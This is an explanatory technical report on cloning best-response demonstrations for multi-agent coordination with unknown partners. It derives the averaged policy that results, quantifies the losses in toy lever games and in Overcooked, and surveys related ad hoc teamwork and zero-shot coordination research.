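# Behaviour cloning from best responses and coordination with an unknown partner

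## What is the coordination problem, and whose behaviour is being cloned?

Behaviour cloning (BC) trains an agent by supervised learning. A designer records a skilled demonstrator and fits a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. This causes a problem when the demonstrator had a teammate, because the right action may depend on who the teammate was, and the recorded situation may not show who that was. The problem matters most for agents that must later work with partners they have never met.

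Two robots approaching each other in a corridor face a simple coordination problem. Each can swerve left or right, and they pass safely if their choices are compatible. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that if each robot learns by self-play, practising with copies of itself, every training run settles on a side at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

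### The game and its terms

Two agents act in one environment and receive the same reward. The designer controls the *ego agent*. The other agent, the *partner*, comes from elsewhere and follows a fixed policy that the ego agent cannot see. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) set out this problem as a challenge for the field. It describes a teammate that "is what it is", either because it is an old system or because other people programmed it. If the teammate's strategy is fixed, the paper recommends learning that strategy and then playing the best response to it.

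A *state* $s$ describes the environment at one moment. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in that state. One run of the game, from the start to the time limit, is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it (many papers shrink later rewards slightly by a discount factor). Write $J(\pi, p)$ for the average return of ego policy $\pi$ with partner policy $p$. The *best response* to $p$ is the policy that earns the most with that partner:

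$$BR(p) = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, p)$$

A *partner type* is one such fixed way of playing. The *common best response* to a population of types is the single policy with the highest average return over all of them. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, defines both. With any given partner, the common best response may earn much less than the best response to that partner.

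Why should the partner's identity matter so much, if the ego agent can see the whole state? Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, treat the fixed partner as part of the ego agent's environment. If $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ when the ego agent does $a$ and the partner does $b$, then with both players seeing the full state the ego agent in effect faces

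$$P_p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b p(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

Coordinating with one known partner is an ordinary single-agent decision problem, which has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. A different partner changes the transition probabilities, so the best action in the same state may change too.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research traditions study partners that have not trained together. The older term is *ad hoc teamwork*. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists its three assumptions: the agents have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the learner cannot control its teammates, and all the agents share an objective. Teammates may also have private aims, as long as these do not conflict with the shared objective.

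Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, posed a different problem. Several designers build agents separately, knowing that the agents will meet strangers, and must decide which learning rule they should all use. In the paper's example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. A match scores 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. The levers have no labels, so the players can't tell the nine apart, and choosing among them at random scores about 0.11 on average. Designers who all reason this way will have their agents pull the 0.9 lever.

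Treutlein and colleagues use the same game to distinguish ad hoc teamwork from zero-shot coordination. In ad hoc teamwork, the ego agent needs a best response to some distribution of teammates, who may be poor at coordinating. If they are self-play agents, each has learned to pull one of the nine levers with a reward of 1, and the ego agent can do no better than guess among the nine. Choosing the 0.9 lever would give it no reward, since no self-play partner pulls it. Zero-shot coordination instead assumes that the partner was also designed to coordinate with strangers.

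Later authors do not consistently distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, treat the terms as synonyms, Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork, and *ZSC-Eval* uses "zero-shot coordination" for any test with unseen partners. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, keep the stricter meaning, in which the designers may share a general learning rule but nothing specific to the game. They test language models in small games, one of which offers a choice between a guaranteed joint score of 5 and a gamble on a signal whose meaning the players never agreed on. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both gambled but read the signal in opposite ways, each treating its own reading as the "natural" one.

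Cloning best responses falls under ad hoc teamwork, as Treutlein and colleagues use the term, because the partners are fixed and have not been prepared for the ego agent.

### What behaviour cloning minimises

The training data are pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, each a state and the action that the demonstrator took there. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy with the lowest average cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

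Under logarithmic loss, a policy that gives the recorded action probability 1 has a loss of 0 on that example. The loss is 0.69 at probability 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, so training steers the fitted policy away from ruling out anything the demonstrator did. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) explains that minimising this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, which means training picks the available policy under which the recorded behaviour is most probable.

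The formula does not include the game's reward, so a cloned policy can do well only to the extent that the demonstrator did well and the inputs contain the information the demonstrator's choice depended on.

### Cloning the partner, or cloning the responder

Most readers who know behaviour cloning from this field probably know it as a way to imitate people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of humans playing a cooking game, about 16 joint games for each kitchen, and cloned the players from half of the recordings. They then trained an ego agent to play with this clone by reinforcement learning, which, unlike cloning, uses the reward. At test time, a second clone, fitted to the other half of the recordings, played the human.

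Strouse and colleagues call this recipe "behavioral cloning play". The clone is a model of the partner, as it is in later work. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) builds its human models in the same way, and *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for ad hoc teamwork, still includes test partners cloned from the 2019 recordings.

Carroll and colleagues also tested the human clone as the ego agent. Paired with the stand-in human, it generally did better than self-play agents but worse than the agent trained by reinforcement learning against a clone. This experiment is closer to the subject of this report, but its demonstrators were ordinary people playing with other people, and nobody had optimised either player against the other.

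The other use of cloning copies the *responder*, an artificial agent trained only to play well with one partner. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a clone as a baseline for its own method, which also receives a record of earlier episodes with the partner. The label "BC" in results tables can therefore mean a clone of a human or a clone of a best response, and readers can infer little about one from the other's score.

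### How best-response demonstrations are made

Someone first has to produce a varied set of partners. *ZSC-Eval* does it by giving each partner a private taste. Its designers list events in the game, such as picking up a dish, and add a weighted count of them to the normal reward $r$:

$$r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w \cdot \phi(s, a)$$

Here $a$ is the joint action of both players, $\phi$ marks which events have just occurred and $w$ holds the weights. The partner trains on $r_w$, while its responder trains on $r$. Including $r$ in the partner's reward discourages sabotage, and limiting the size and number of the weights excludes very strange behaviour. In the cooking game, for example, one partner may lose 20 points whenever it takes a dish from the dispenser. It will tend to avoid taking dishes, so its responder has to fetch them for any soup to be served.

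The two learn at the same time, which produces a partner and an approximate best response to it. The response is approximate because exact best responses are infeasible to compute in all but small games, so a demonstrator is only the best policy that one training run found. *JaxAHT* reports that reinforcement learning from scratch against a single teammate often underestimates the return that a best response could earn.

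The last step is to let each pair play and record the games. The dataset in *CooT* draws on 36 pairs, 21 from a method that gives partners hidden tastes of the kind just described and 15 from one that directly rewards variety across the population. The first group contributed 250 joint episodes per pair and the second 200, for a total of 8,250 per kitchen. Thirty of every 250 episodes came from half-trained versions, so some of the "best-response" play is fairly mediocre.

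Each responder has only ever played with one partner, so its training has built in that partner's habits and it doesn't need to identify who it is playing with. Wang, Chuang and colleagues tested how specialised this makes the responders by matching partners from the training set with responders from the test set, and the reverse, in one kitchen. Only the original pairs scored highly.

The learner has less information, because its *pooled demonstrations* merge all the responders' play into one dataset without partner labels, and the basic clone, a *memoryless policy*, sees only the current state. When two responders act differently in the same state, each action is right for that responder's partner, but the clone cannot tell the two cases apart and can at best reproduce the mixture of actions.

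### Overcooked

The cooking game is Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. Both cooks choose from the same six actions: four moves, standing still, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the cook is facing.

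How much the partner matters depends on the kitchen layout. Carroll and colleagues introduced five layouts, and *CooT* uses three of them along with two variants.

| Layout | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Two cooks share a tight space and easily collide |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a nearly self-contained workspace, with different strengths; they share two pots |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks circulate through a narrow ring between ingredients and pots |
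| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can complete a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A long central counter narrows the paths; passing onions across it saves walking |
| Bothway Coordination (variant) | Both cooks reach onions and pots, but only one side has the dishes and the hatch |
| Coordination Ring Multi-recipe (variant) | Tomatoes join the onions, and five soups earn points |

Raw returns are hard to compare across partners. In Asymmetric Advantages, the best response to one test partner in *CooT* earned 80 points, while the best responses to several others earned 220. A return of 80 is as good as possible with the first partner but poor with the others. *ZSC-Eval* therefore introduced *BR-prox*, which divides the ego agent's return with a partner by the return of that partner's best response. A value of 1 means that the ego agent did as well as the best response.

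According to Jing and colleagues, a newer version, OvercookedV2, limits each cook's view to part of the kitchen, randomizes the starting positions, changes the requested recipe after each successful delivery, and deducts points for wrong deliveries. An agent may be uncertain about both the kitchen and its partner.

### A lever game with two partners

Overcooked is too large to work through by hand, so we use a smaller game adapted from the lever game of Hu and colleagues. It keeps the problem of coordinating with an unknown partner. The ego agent meets partner A with probability 70% and partner B with probability 30%. Partner A always pulls lever L and partner B always pulls lever R. The ego agent pulls a lever at the same time as its partner, without knowing which partner it has, and may choose L, R or a safe lever S.

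| Ego agent pulls | Score with partner A | Score with partner B |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The partner stays the same throughout play, whether that lasts one pull or many. The game has only one state, which looks the same with either partner. The best response to A is always to pull L and the best response to B is always to pull R, so a designer who records both responders will never see either of them touch S.

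## What does a cloned policy learn from best responses to many partners?

Suppose the designer of the lever game records a thousand pulls, about 700 by A's responder and 300 by B's, deletes the partner labels and fits a memoryless policy. The dataset then contains a single state, paired with L about 700 times and with R about 300 times. The clone can learn only how often each lever was pulled. In a game with many states, it can learn only these frequencies for each state.

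### Deriving the mixture

Let $p(i)$ be the share of recorded time steps that come from games between partner type $i$ and its best response $\pi_i^{br}$, and let $d_i(s)$ be the fraction of those steps at which the state is $s$. *DM²* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) defines a quantity similar to $d_i(s)$ for an agent whose teammates' policies are fixed, but gives later steps less weight. There is no such discount here because cloning counts every recorded step equally.

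Draw one training example at random. The probability that it comes from a game with partner $i$, has state $s$ and records action $a$ is

$$p(i)\, d_i(s)\, \pi_i^{br}(a \mid s).$$

With unlimited data, the average in the cloning loss becomes an expectation over these probabilities:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_i \sum_s \sum_a p(i)\, d_i(s)\, \pi_i^{br}(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The factor $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ does not contain $i$, because the policy never receives the label. That makes it possible to add up the partners first, one state at a time. Write $D(s) = \sum_j p(j)\, d_j(s)$ for the share of the whole dataset that has state $s$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example with state $s$ came from partner $i$ is

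$$p(i \mid s) = \frac{p(i)\, d_i(s)}{D(s)}.$$

Substituting this into the loss gives

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_s D(s) \sum_a m(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s), \qquad m(a \mid s) = \sum_i p(i \mid s)\, \pi_i^{br}(a \mid s).$$

Each state now contributes its own cross-entropy between $m$ and $\pi$. That cross-entropy equals the entropy of $m$, which training cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $m$ to $\pi$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal (Gibbs' inequality). So the policy that minimises the loss is

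$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i p(i \mid s)\, \pi_i^{br}(a \mid s)$$

at every state that occurs in the data.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this for any teacher that acts on information its student lacks, and call the result "policy averaging". Here the missing information is the partner type. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, give the same mixture as the policy an observer would clone from infinite data on an unlabelled group of experts.

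The proof assumes that the policy class contains every possible policy on the given input. A lookup table satisfies this, and a large network comes close. With finite data, a cloned table holds the observed action frequencies at visited states and a uniform distribution elsewhere (*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, 2022). A network also produces some action at an unvisited state, but the loss does not determine which. The formula also assumes that each responder is memoryless. If a responder uses memory, its average behaviour in state $s$ replaces $\pi_i^{br}(a \mid s)$.

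The lever game has only one state, so $d_A(s) = d_B(s) = 1$ and the weights are $p(A) = 0.7$ and $p(B) = 0.3$. The clone pulls L 70% of the time and R 30% of the time, and it never pulls S. Its loss is 0.61, the lowest any memoryless policy can reach. If it moved half its probability to S, leaving L and R in the same proportion, the loss would rise to 1.30, even though S is the safe lever.

The weights $p(i)$ depend on how the designer collected the data, and they need not match how often the ego agent will meet each partner. In the *CooT* dataset, each partner from the hidden-taste group supplies 3.0% of the episodes and each of the others supplies 2.4%. Episode length also matters. If games with partner B lasted twice as long as games with A, the lever clone would pull L only 54% of the time.

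### What survives the averaging

Where all the best responses agree, averaging them changes nothing. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) use this property in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*. In their example, two players score by pulling the same rewarded arm. One situation has a single good arm, which every partner pulls, and the other has two, so partners settle on one by convention. The average best response puts all its probability on the good arm in the first situation and divides it between the two good arms in the second. The paper's average gives each partner equal weight, whereas cloning weights partners by how often they reach the state. The paper's agent also multiplies the average by a module trained for the particular partner, while a clone has only the average.

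*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) reports the same division in an image model that learns from a teacher given a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. The student fully learns behaviour that does not depend on the close-up, but when the teacher's answers do depend on it, the student learns their average over all the examples that look alike to it.

Better fitting does not help with the averaged part. In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) give a sufficient condition for a student to match its teacher exactly: given the student's observation, the teacher's extra information does not affect the teacher's action. If the teacher acts differently in two situations that look the same to the student, and such situations occur with nonzero probability, some mismatch must remain. In the lever game, a clone with the partner label could reach a loss of 0 because each responder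 always pulls the same lever, so the whole 0.61 is due to the missing label. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) gives the condition in terms of the demonstrators: a single cloned policy matches the best loss of a demonstrator-aware model only if all the demonstrators have identical policies. When the demonstrators are best responders, their policies need to match only at states that more than one of them visits.

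The average also leaves out every action that no responder took. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a row of doors. One door needs a long code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the others, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes from episode to episode. The teacher knows which door is good and opens it at once, so its demonstrations never include the code. A clone opens the uncoded doors at random, and with four doors in all, its average reward is −0.67. The coded door corresponds to lever S.

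Actions that gather information disappear in the same way. In one navigation task in *RAIL*, the teacher sees all neighbouring cells and never needs to turn, whereas the student sees only three cells ahead and must turn to look around. Similarly, a best responder has no reason to test who its partner is, so its recordings contain no deliberate tests for a clone to copy.

The clone also loses each responder's consistency within a game. Each recorded game was played by one responder, but the clone draws its action afresh at every step. In a ten-pull game, A's responder chooses L every time, while the clone does so with probability $0.7^{10}$, about 3%. Nearly all the clone's ten-pull games therefore mix the two levers, which neither responder ever did. For data from several policies, *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) similarly distinguishes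 the future states that an averaged policy leads to from the average of the future states that the separate policies lead to.

A clone can score far worse than the experts it imitates. Zhan and colleagues trained a pair of experts to reach the corner of a 10-by-10 grid while making their pooled behaviour as useless as possible to an imitator. The agents lost 1 point per step. The experts averaged −15.27 and a clone of their combined policy averaged −45.18, compared with −9 for an optimal policy. They trained the clone on a million recorded time steps, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap. Best responders aren't trained to frustrate imitators, so we can't infer much about Overcooked from the size of this gap.

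### What "partner-agnostic" means

Call the policy's input $x$ and the partner type $i$. A policy is partner-agnostic if

$$\pi(a \mid x, i) = \pi(a \mid x)$$

for every partner: the same input always gives the same action distribution. Any policy that does not receive the partner label satisfies this, however much history it receives. The property becomes restrictive only when the input is small. A memoryless policy, for example, gives two partners the same distribution of responses whenever they bring about the same state.

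It does not follow that a memoryless policy behaves the same with everyone. Different partners lead it into different states, and a state can itself be evidence about the partner. To see how much this can matter, add a lamp to the lever game. Partner A has the lamp on during 90% of pulls and partner B during 10%, whatever the ego agent does. The game now has two states, and for the state "lamp on" the frequencies are $d_A(s) = 0.9$ and $d_B(s) = 0.1$. Then

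$$p(A \mid \text{on}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.9}{0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.63}{0.66} \approx 0.95.$$

With the lamp off, the same calculation gives 0.07 / 0.34, or about 0.21. The clone pulls L 95% of the time when the lamp is on and 21% of the time when it is off. Averaged over both states, it pulls L on 88% of its turns with partner A and on 28% with partner B. The clone has no memory or partner label and is partner-agnostic in the sense above, but it still adapts fairly well because the lamp's state usually indicates which partner it has.

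In Overcooked, a single state can give weak evidence of a partner's preferences. For example, a cook holding a dish probably isn't one that dislikes handling dishes. Other preferences don't show in a single state. Wang, Chuang and colleagues describe two test partners that differ in whether they lose or gain reward for standing still, and a snapshot shows where a cook is standing but not how long it has been there.

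A state can also be misleading evidence about the partner, because $p(i \mid s)$ describes the training data and the clone's own games may differ from those data. The ego agent had no control over the lamp, but its own actions determine much of a kitchen's state. Responders to a dish-averse partner carry dishes more often than other responders do, so in the training data a dish in the ego agent's hands is evidence of that partner. If the clone picks up a dish while playing with someone else, its next actions shift towards those of the dish-averse partner's responder, even though its current partner has done nothing to suggest an aversion to dishes.

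### Policies that can represent several answers

A more expressive policy would avoid one kind of averaging. Suppose a robot in a corridor must swerve fully left (−1) for 70% of partners and fully right (+1) for the other 30%. A network that outputs a single steering value and is trained with squared error will learn −0.4, a slight drift to the left that no responder chose. Dong, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-D*, call this "mode-averaging", where a *mode* is one of several distinct ways to do the task. They also describe the opposite failure, "mode collapse", in which the policy reproduces one demonstrated way and drops the others.

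Their remedy is a diffusion policy. During training, the method adds random noise to recorded actions and the network learns to remove it. At play time, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in steps to produce an action sequence. Different starting noise can lead to different actions in the same state, so the policy can swerve fully left in some runs and fully right in others, with nothing in between.

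This keeps both answers in their 70:30 proportion, but it does not indicate which one the current partner needs. The extra expressiveness doesn't help with a choice among levers, because an ordinary classifier can already output 70% L and 30% R. A perfect diffusion policy would produce the same distribution, so it would still pull L on 70% of its turns with partner B.

*MIMIC-D* does achieve coordination. Two robot arms had to carry a basket past an obstacle on the same side, and they succeeded in 95% of 20 trials while each sampled its own plan. But Dong and colleagues trained the arms' policies jointly, included information about the other agent in each policy's observations, and had each policy replan after carrying out only the first part of its plan. Once one arm begins to move left, the other can respond. The diffusion model can generate either route, and the observations let the arms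 settle on the same one.

In *PADiff*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply diffusion to ad hoc teamwork and similarly argue that standard diffusion models lack the means to predict teammates and adapt to them. They therefore also give their policy a window of recent states and add a training objective that makes it predict its teammates' goals. The paper reports an average improvement of 35% across three environments for the complete system, which has more information about its teammates than a memoryless clone.

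### Sorting policies by their input

The derivation of the mixture never used the fact that $s$ was a single state. Replace $s$ by any input $x$ that includes the current state, and the best clone becomes

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_i p(i \mid x)\, \pi_i^{br}(a \mid s),$$

where $p(i \mid x)$ is the share of training examples with input $x$ that came from partner $i$. The responders' answers stay the same, and only the weights change.

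| Input to the policy | Weight on the response to partner $i$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current state $s$ | $p(i \mid s)$ | Plain behaviour cloning |
| State and current episode so far, $h$ | $p(i \mid h, s)$ | Recurrent cloning (BC-RNN) |
| State, current episode and earlier episodes with the same partner, $C$ | $p(i \mid C, h, s)$ | *CooT*, with a short stretch of recent states as $h$ |
| State and partner label | 1 for the labelled partner, 0 for the rest | Cloning with known partner types |

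Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022), in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, start from the same expression. The policy they want is a mixture of expert responses, each weighted by the probability of the corresponding partner type given the partner's observed behaviour. Unlike pooled demonstrations, their training data are grouped by partner.

Nothing in the table requires a different loss. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) writes the cloning loss with an input $h_t$ that may include part or all of the past, but the formula is otherwise the same as for plain cloning. *CooT* also trains with cross-entropy on the best responder's action. The network can stay the same too, because a transformer with space for earlier episodes becomes a policy without them if that space is left blank. *CooT* starts its first episode with a new partner this way, with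 a context of empty trajectories.

With unlimited data, adding an input can never raise the lowest achievable loss, because the policy can ignore it. That loss falls whenever the new input helps to tell apart partners whose responders disagree. The loss measures how well the policy predicts the demonstrators, and how much, if at all, a lower loss improves reward depends on the game.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues classify these policies differently. In Appendix G, they describe plain cloning as a map from $s$ to $a$, recurrent cloning as a map from $(h, s)$ to $a$, and *CooT* as a map from $(C, s)$ to $a$. They call both kinds of cloning partner-agnostic, meaning that the same state produces the same action whoever the partner is, "since no partner-specific information is available at test time". They must mean the same *state* rather than the same complete input, since *CooT* also gives the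 same distribution whenever its complete input is the same.

The claim holds exactly for plain cloning. The network computes its action distribution only from $s$ and weights that are fixed after training, so changing the partner while keeping $s$ the same does not change the distribution, regardless of the amount of data, training or capacity. The reason given for the claim is slightly too strong even here, because a state such as "lamp on" does carry information about the partner. For recurrent cloning, the inputs do not guarantee the same distribution with every partner, since $h$ contains what the partner has done so far in the episode.

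## How much is lost by ignoring who the partner is?

The lever game is small enough for us to calculate the loss exactly. The clone pulls L 70% of the time, so on average it scores 0.7 per pull with partner A and 0.3 with partner B. It meets A 70% of the time, which gives an overall average of

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

| Policy | Score with A | Score with B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
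| Clone of the pooled responders | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Always L | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Always S | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| L with A and R with B (requires knowing the partner) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A memoryless policy that doesn't know the partner cannot beat S, because mixing levers only averages their rewards of 0.70 for L, 0.30 for R and 0.80 for S. S is therefore the common best response among memoryless policies. S gives the same reward whatever the partner does, unlike the 0.9 lever in the game of Hu and colleagues, which gives a reward only when both players pull it.

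The clone earns 0.42 less than an agent that knows its partner. Of this, 0.20 is the *loss from not knowing the partner*, the gap between 1 and the 0.80 that the best memoryless policy earns. The other 0.22, between 0.80 and 0.58, is the *loss from copying informed demonstrators*. The informed responders never needed to pull S, so the clone can't learn to pull it.

A little over half of the reward lost by copying is lost by choosing at random. A clone that always took its most probable action would pull L every time and earn 0.70. The remaining loss of 0.10 comes from not pulling the safe lever.

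Both losses depend on how common each partner is. If A and B were equally common, the clone would earn 0.50 and S would still earn 0.80, so copying would lose 0.30. If A made up 90% of partners, always pulling L would be best, earning 0.90. The clone would earn 0.82, so copying would lose only 0.08.

### Better imitation can mean a lower score

Moving half of the clone's probability to S more than doubles its loss but raises the average score from 0.58 to 0.69. Always pulling S gives the highest score and an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to every action the responders took.

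A small enough imitation error does guarantee a good return. Mammadov and colleagues quote a bound from Xu, Li and Yu for a student whose average divergence from its teacher is at most $\varepsilon$. If no reward exceeds $R$ in size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the student's return falls short of the teacher's by at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

For a single pull, $\gamma = 0$ and $R = 1$. The clone's divergence from the responders is 0.61, so the bound allows a shortfall of up to 2.2, although no shortfall in this game can exceed 1. More data would not tighten the bound, because the missing partner label keeps the divergence at 0.61.

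The recordings would also be the same if S gave a reward of 0 or 0.99 instead of 0.8. No method can determine from them alone whether S is worth pulling, so the designer has to supply further information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) uses a prior over rewards, which specifies in advance how much reward exploration might lose. The agent relies on this prior where the demonstrations don't show what to do, and imitates the expert directly where there is no gap in information.

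The loss comes from copying a demonstrator who knows more than the clone does, not from cloning itself. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a benchmark for self-driving cars, includes a simple maze in which an agent must reach a goal quickly. When the expert saw the whole maze and the imitator saw only part of it, the clone never learned to explore and did worse than a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the same partial view. When both had the same view, whether full or partial, cloning quickly reached the maximum return. Likewise, in the lever game, a clone of a demonstrator who didn't know its partner and always pulled S would earn 0.80.

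Copying a better-informed teacher can hurt a student far more than lacking the teacher's information does. Weihs and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student sees only nearby cells. Suppose the corridor extends ten cells each way and the student sees one cell ahead. The teacher needs 10 steps. A student that walks to one end, and turns back if the goal isn't there, needs 19 on average. A clone trained on the teacher's choice at every position steps left or right at random until one end comes into view, which takes 81 steps on average, and then needs another 10 on average to reach the goal. Not knowing where the goal is therefore adds 9 steps, and copying the teacher adds another 72.

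### The average of the bests and the best average

The same two costs appear in any game of this kind. Let $p(i)$ now be the probability that the ego agent meets partner $i$, and let $J(\pi, i)$ be its average return with that partner. No policy can earn more with partner $i$ than the best response to $i$ does. Weighting this fact by $p(i)$ and adding up the partners gives

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i p(i)\, J(\pi, i) \;\le\; \sum_i p(i)\, \max_{\pi} J(\pi, i).$$

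The left side is the return of the common best response, which has to use one policy for every partner. The right side lets the agent choose a different policy for each partner. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information, and here it is the return the agent loses by not knowing its partner. The two sides are equal only if a single policy is a best response to every partner the agent might meet.

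The clone is also a single policy, so its return can't exceed the left side. The shortfall is the loss from copying. The cloning objective does not contain $J$, so nothing in it keeps this loss small.

### Learning a common response from rewards

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can find the safe lever because it tries different levers and learns from their scores. In Fictitious Co-Play, the method of Strouse and colleagues, a designer trains 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds and keeps three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. The designer then uses reinforcement learning to train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these frozen snapshots. The new agent's objective is the left side of the inequality, with equal weight on every snapshot.

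In the lever game, this procedure would lead to S if the training population contained A and B in equal numbers, and to L if more than 80% of the population pulled L. The common best response is therefore best only for the population the designer chose.

The choice of training partners made a large difference in Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues tested their agent in five kitchens with partners from outside the training population. It averaged 10.6 deliveries per episode with a clone of human players and 8.6 with randomly initialised partners. When they left untrained and half-trained snapshots out of the training population, these averages fell to 4.7 and 1.0.

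Adding partners helps only if they differ. *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) uses a game in which one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table and the other picks a column. Many cells give the full score of 1, but most of them require both players to have settled on the same cell. The first column is safer because it scores 1 with either of two rows. Agents trained as common best responses to a population reliably learned this safer solution when the population was trained with a bonus for diversity. Without the bonus, agents from separate training runs scored only slightly better than chance when paired with each other.

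Cloning first and then training the clone with reinforcement learning can still miss a good action that the clone never tries. In the lever game, the clone would soon learn from rewards to pull L every time, but since it never tries S, it would stay at 0.70 unless something forced it to explore. Weihs and colleagues raise the same problem with their row of doors, where the safe door needs a long code. An agent that starts as a clone has to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance, which they conclude is strictly worse than starting without the clone.

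### Does a single response neglect the partner?

Even a perfect common best response does worse than it could if it knew the partner. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, object that population methods learn one response for all partners and neglect differences in how they behave. *PECAN* (2023), which presents a method that estimates a partner's skill level and passes it to the policy, makes the same objection and argues that a common best response will struggle with any partner unlike those in training, however diverse the training population was.

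But a single policy does not have to behave the same way with everyone. Suppose the lever game lasts ten pulls and the ego agent can remember its scores. It can pull L first, learn from the score which partner it has, and choose correctly from then on. Its average total is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 9 = 9.7,$$

compared with 8 for always pulling S and 10 for knowing the partner from the start. The cost of not knowing falls from 0.20 to 0.03 per pull. The agents in Fictitious Co-Play do have a memory, in the form of a recurrent network, so their training objective rewards this kind of adaptation.

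Training may still fail to find the adaptive policy. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) argues that adapting requires several strategies and a long memory, whereas a "static, generalist policy" is easier to learn, and training often gets stuck on one. The paper illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, using a code that differs from one Alice to another. Bob sees the signal and either guesses the number, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or bails out, scoring 0. He then learns the true number.

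Bailing out corresponds to lever S. If every one-to-one code is equally likely, a Bob who always reads the signals in the same way loses half a point per round on average, so the best fixed policy is to bail out every time and score 0. A Bob who remembers earlier rounds can do much better. He can bail out the first time he sees each of three signals, guess when they recur, and work out the fourth by elimination. He bails out in only three rounds and averages about 13 of the possible 16 points.

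Ni and colleagues compared a single Bob, trained on a pool of Alices, with a method that infers Alice's intentions and then selects a Bob specialised for her. The two did about equally well with small pools, but the single Bob fell behind as the pool grew. So the objection is right about what training tends to produce, at least in this game, but wrong if it means that a common best response can't adapt. For a memoryless policy, the objection holds in full whenever the state doesn't show who the partner is.

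### When one policy is enough

A policy that isn't told who the partner is loses nothing if the state reveals it. If the lamp from the previous section were on whenever the partner was A and off whenever it was B, the clone would choose correctly every time and earn 1. If the lamp is right 90% of the time, the clone earns 0.83, while the best policy that can see the lamp earns 0.90 by pulling L when it is on and S when it is off. Not knowing the partner then loses 0.10 and copying loses another 0.07, so an imperfect clue reduces both losses.

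The loss also disappears if one policy is a best response to every partner. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) provides a way to state this precisely. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and the *minimum coverage set* is the smallest such set. Nothing is lost by ignoring the partner exactly when the minimum coverage set contains a single policy. In the lever game with only partners A and B, it contains two policies, always L and always R.

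S is missing from that set because it is not a best response to either partner. The set contains what an agent needs once it has identified its partner, but may leave out what it should do while still unsure. However, Rahman and colleagues allow any partner policy, including random ones. Against a partner that pulls L and R equally often, L and R each earn 0.5 and S earns 0.8, so S would also belong to the set.

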